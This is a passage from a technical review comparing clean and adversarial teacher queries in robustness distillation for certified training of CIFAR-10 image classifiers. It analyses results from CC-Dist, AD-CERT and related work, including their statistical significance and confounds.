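None of the six differences exceeds its margin, though the difference in AutoAttack accuracy at 2/255 comes close. De Palma concludes from the results at 2/255 that clean features are preferable, but the difference there could be due to chance, and the results at 8/255 don't favour either input.

The six runs also show that the clean run at 8/255 was lucky. Its certified accuracy of 35.52% was 0.48 points higher than that of the run with adversarial features, but the six-run average was 35.05%, almost exactly what the adversarial features achieved.

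In the same comparison at 2/255, clean features are ahead by 0.20 points in standard accuracy, 0.46 in AutoAttack accuracy and 0.28 in certified accuracy. The margins of error are smaller because an average is more precise than a single run, and the AutoAttack difference just exceeds its margin of 0.45. One borderline result in six comparisons isn't surprising.

If the effect at 2/255 is real, the attack may explain part of it. At this limit, CC-Dist attacks the student with 8 steps of PGD that can reach 2.1 times the limit, or 4.2/255. The teacher seems to have trained on attacks within the ordinary limit, so the adversarial query gave it images up to about twice as far from the originals as those it trained on. An adversarial query that stayed within 2/255 might have done better. At 8/255, the attack stays within the limit, and the clean features had no consistent advantage.

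CC-Dist is another method that changing the teacher's input can't improve much. At 8/255, averaged over six runs, CC-Dist was only 0.34 points above CC-IBP in AutoAttack accuracy and 0.16 in certified accuracy, both within the noise. The teacher clearly improved only standard accuracy there, by 1.05 points. At 2/255, it added 1.76 points of standard accuracy and 0.92 of certified accuracy.

Changing the student's input in the feature term also made little difference. De Palma tried matching h_S(x) to h_T(x), giving both networks the original image, while the CC-IBP part of the loss still used attacks and bounds. The best of these students had 81.52% standard and 64.50% certified accuracy at 2/255, and 55.47% and 35.06% at 8/255. All four figures are within half a percentage point of CC-Dist's. The CC-IBP part presumably provides most of the robustness, whichever images the feature term uses.

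### AD-CERT with clean and adversarial outputs

Melis and colleagues found a larger effect. They tested AD-CERT on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and replaced T(x) with T(x') in the KL term:

| Version | Standard accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust teacher, clean query | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.85% |
| Robust teacher, adversarial query | 51.79% | 35.84% | 35.03% |
| Ordinarily trained teacher, clean query | 53.31% | 36.34% | 35.37% |
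| CC-IBP, no teacher | 53.80% | 35.57% | 34.80% |

The clean query was better by 1.90 points in standard accuracy, 0.85 in AutoAttack accuracy and 0.82 in certified accuracy.

In a separate experiment, Melis and colleagues trained AD-CERT with a clean query and three random seeds. Standard accuracy was 53.76 ± 0.09%, AutoAttack accuracy 36.75 ± 0.07% and certified accuracy 35.78 ± 0.15%. If the ± figures are standard deviations, the difference between two single runs should have a standard deviation of about 0.13 points for standard accuracy, 0.10 for AutoAttack accuracy and 0.21 for certified accuracy. The measured differences are 15, 9 and 4 times as large, respectively.

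That somewhat overstates the certainty, because three runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. A 95% test that accounts for this requires differences of at least 0.55, 0.43 and 0.91 points. The differences in standard and AutoAttack accuracy are well above their thresholds, while the difference in certified accuracy is just below its threshold.

Students trained with adversarial queries may also vary more between seeds. Melis and colleagues didn't measure this, but their three CC-Dist runs had larger spreads of 0.54, 0.28 and 0.32. Even if the adversarial-query version varied that much, the differences would still be 2.3 to 3.5 times their standard deviations. The clean query is therefore very likely better in this setting.

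A comparison with MTL-IBP shows how much of the teacher's benefit the adversarial query removes. MTL-IBP has the same structure as AD-CERT but uses the correct label on attacked images instead of a teacher. Averaged over three seeds, it reached 53.54% standard, 35.42% AutoAttack and 35.05% certified accuracy. With an adversarial query, AD-CERT had nearly the same certified accuracy, slightly higher AutoAttack accuracy and 1.75 points lower standard accuracy. A designer who had tried only the adversarial query would probably have concluded that the teacher wasn't worth using.

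The result fits the expectation that the teacher's input matters more when the teacher's output replaces the label. It also fits the idea that an adversarial query conflicts with the IBP term, which has half the weight at this limit. A more ordinary explanation is that attacks lower the teacher's confidence in the correct class, so the student learns from weaker targets. Melis and colleagues did not report the teacher's outputs on the attacked images, so their experiment can't be used to distinguish between these explanations.

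### Replacing the robust teacher with an ordinary one

More surprisingly, the third row of the AD-CERT table shows that the ordinarily trained teacher with a clean query produced a better student than the robust teacher with an adversarial query. Its student was ahead by 1.52 points in standard accuracy, 0.50 in AutoAttack accuracy and 0.34 in certified accuracy. The first two differences pass the 95% test above, but the third does not.

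With a non-robust teacher, AD-CERT did 0.35 to 0.48 points worse on the three measures, which could be due to chance. With the robust teacher but a different input, it did 0.82 to 1.90 points worse. In this setting, the choice of query seems to matter more than whether the teacher is robust.

This makes sense if most of the student's robustness comes from the IBP term and from training it to give a fixed output under attack. When Goldblum and colleagues distilled from an ordinary teacher on clean images alone, the students had no robustness. AD-CERT instead trains the student on attacked images and shows the teacher only clean ones. An ordinary teacher's outputs on clean images are mostly accurate, so they can serve as slightly softened labels.

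CC-Dist gave the opposite result at 2/255, where an ordinary teacher lowered certified accuracy from 64.60% to 62.52%, below the result with no teacher. The 2.08-point drop is well outside the estimated noise margin of 0.83. De Palma describes using a smaller distillation weight with the ordinary teachers (2 instead of 5, each divided by the number of features), so the teacher may not have been the only change.

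The two experiments differ in the perturbation limit, the weight of the bounds, and whether the student matches features or outputs. The last difference seems most likely to explain their different results. An ordinary teacher's features can include patterns that predict the class well but change easily under attack. A student trained to keep these features at their clean values under attack either fails to do so or becomes less robust in the process. The teacher's ten output probabilities contain much less information about how it reached its answer, and for most training images they are close to the correct label.

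In *ProFeAT*, Addepalli, Dey and Babu (2024) provide some support for this from a different setting. They trained WideResNet-34-10 students on CIFAR-100 to match a teacher's features without labels, then froze the students' features and trained only a last layer on labelled clean images. The teacher always received clean images, sometimes cropped or otherwise altered to add variety.

The student had 50.71% standard accuracy and 24.63% accuracy under GAMA, a strong gradient-based attack, when its teacher had learned from unlabelled images by ordinary training. With a teacher trained by TRADES, the student's accuracies rose to 54.86% and 27.17%, even though this teacher's standard accuracy was 11 points lower than the other teacher's. The TRADES teacher had also learned from labels, so its robustness may not explain the whole improvement.

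Another ablation by Addepalli and colleagues keeps the ordinary teacher and changes the target for the student's features on the attacked image. Their full method compares features at two layers. When they used the student's own clean features as the target at both layers, the student had 61.05% standard accuracy and 27.41% accuracy under the GAMA attack. Using the teacher's clean features at one layer changed these to 63.85% and 23.91%, and using them at both gave 65.34% and 22.40%. Matching the teacher at more layers thus raised standard accuracy and lowered robustness.

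The choice of teacher therefore still matters when the query is clean. The AD-CERT result suggests that an ordinary teacher can be good enough when the student matches its outputs, but the CC-Dist and ProFeAT results suggest that a robust teacher is important when the student matches its features.

### How far the two tests carry

Both teacher-input tests use CIFAR-10 and the same seven-layer convolutional network for student and teacher. Neither covers a small student that can't match a much larger teacher, the case that usually motivates robustness distillation. They also don't cover datasets with many similar classes, where a drop in the teacher's confidence under attack might carry more information about the image.

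The attacks also differ from those in most robustness distillation. At 8/255, both methods train with a single-step attack, while AKD uses 7 steps and AdaAD 10. Both methods also start with a tiny perturbation limit and raise it gradually, which takes AD-CERT 120 of its 240 epochs at 8/255. Early in that period, x' is so close to x that the two queries must give nearly the same target. The experiment may therefore understate the effect of querying the teacher on adversarial inputs at the full limit throughout training.

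The settings probably favour the clean query somewhat. De Palma trained several possible teachers, kept the one whose CC-Dist student did best with clean features, and took the distillation weight from earlier experiments with clean features. Melis and colleagues chose their teacher at 8/255 by comparing four candidates with clean-query students, and also tuned α with a clean query. Neither paper describes a separate search for the adversarial query, which might have worked better with a different teacher or a smaller weight on the teacher's outputs.

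De Palma also tuned the settings on the same images used for the final evaluation. This is common in certified training and allows comparison with earlier work, but it can make the chosen version look slightly better than it would on new images. The possible gain is small, but the differences in the CC-Dist test are small too.

Neither test includes a mixture of the two queries. The simplest mixture would use the average of T(x) and T(x') as the target, which also averages the two gradients at any given step. The resulting student need not fall halfway between the students trained on each query alone, because its weights and the attacks against it would change differently during training. A mixture might keep most of the clean query's stability while teaching the student something about how the teacher responds to attacks.

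More runs would settle the CC-Dist question with a modest amount of compute. De Palma's confidence intervals imply that certified accuracy at 8/255 has a standard deviation of about 0.48 points between runs. An 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size would require about 17 runs of each version. Training and verifying a student takes about 7.6 hours on the GPU that De Palma used for timing, so all 34 runs would take roughly 11 days on one such GPU. At 2/255 the results vary less, and five or six runs of each version should be enough to detect a difference of 0.45 points, although verifying each student takes about 30 hours.

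### Ordinary distillation and vision-language models

No published experiment in ordinary robustness distillation seems to change only the teacher's input. The comparison of AKD with RSLAD slightly favoured the adversarial query when the teacher was robust, but the two methods also differ in other loss terms.

Zou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *DARD* for giving the student soft labels from both the original and the attacked image, but it is unclear what they trained. The text and diagram describe labels from both inputs, while the printed loss is essentially ARD's, in which the teacher receives only the original image. They report that their ResNet-18 student had 47.75% AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 45.78% for ARD, and 23.44% on CIFAR-100, compared with 21.54%. Their method also uses a new attack during training, so these gains can't be credited to the teacher's input.

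For vision-language models, which learn to match images with text, no published test seems to vary only the teacher's input either. Results from small image classifiers may not carry over to these models, because their teachers are often large networks that had only ordinary training, and their outputs can change drastically under attack.

The missing experiment would be easy to run in ordinary distillation because it needs no verifier. One could replace T(x) with T(x') in ARD, change nothing else, and repeat the comparison over several seeds. Ideally, the comparison would include one teacher whose outputs change a lot under the student's attacks and one whose outputs hardly change. The two queries should produce nearly the same student with the second teacher, so a large difference would suggest a flaw in the experiment.
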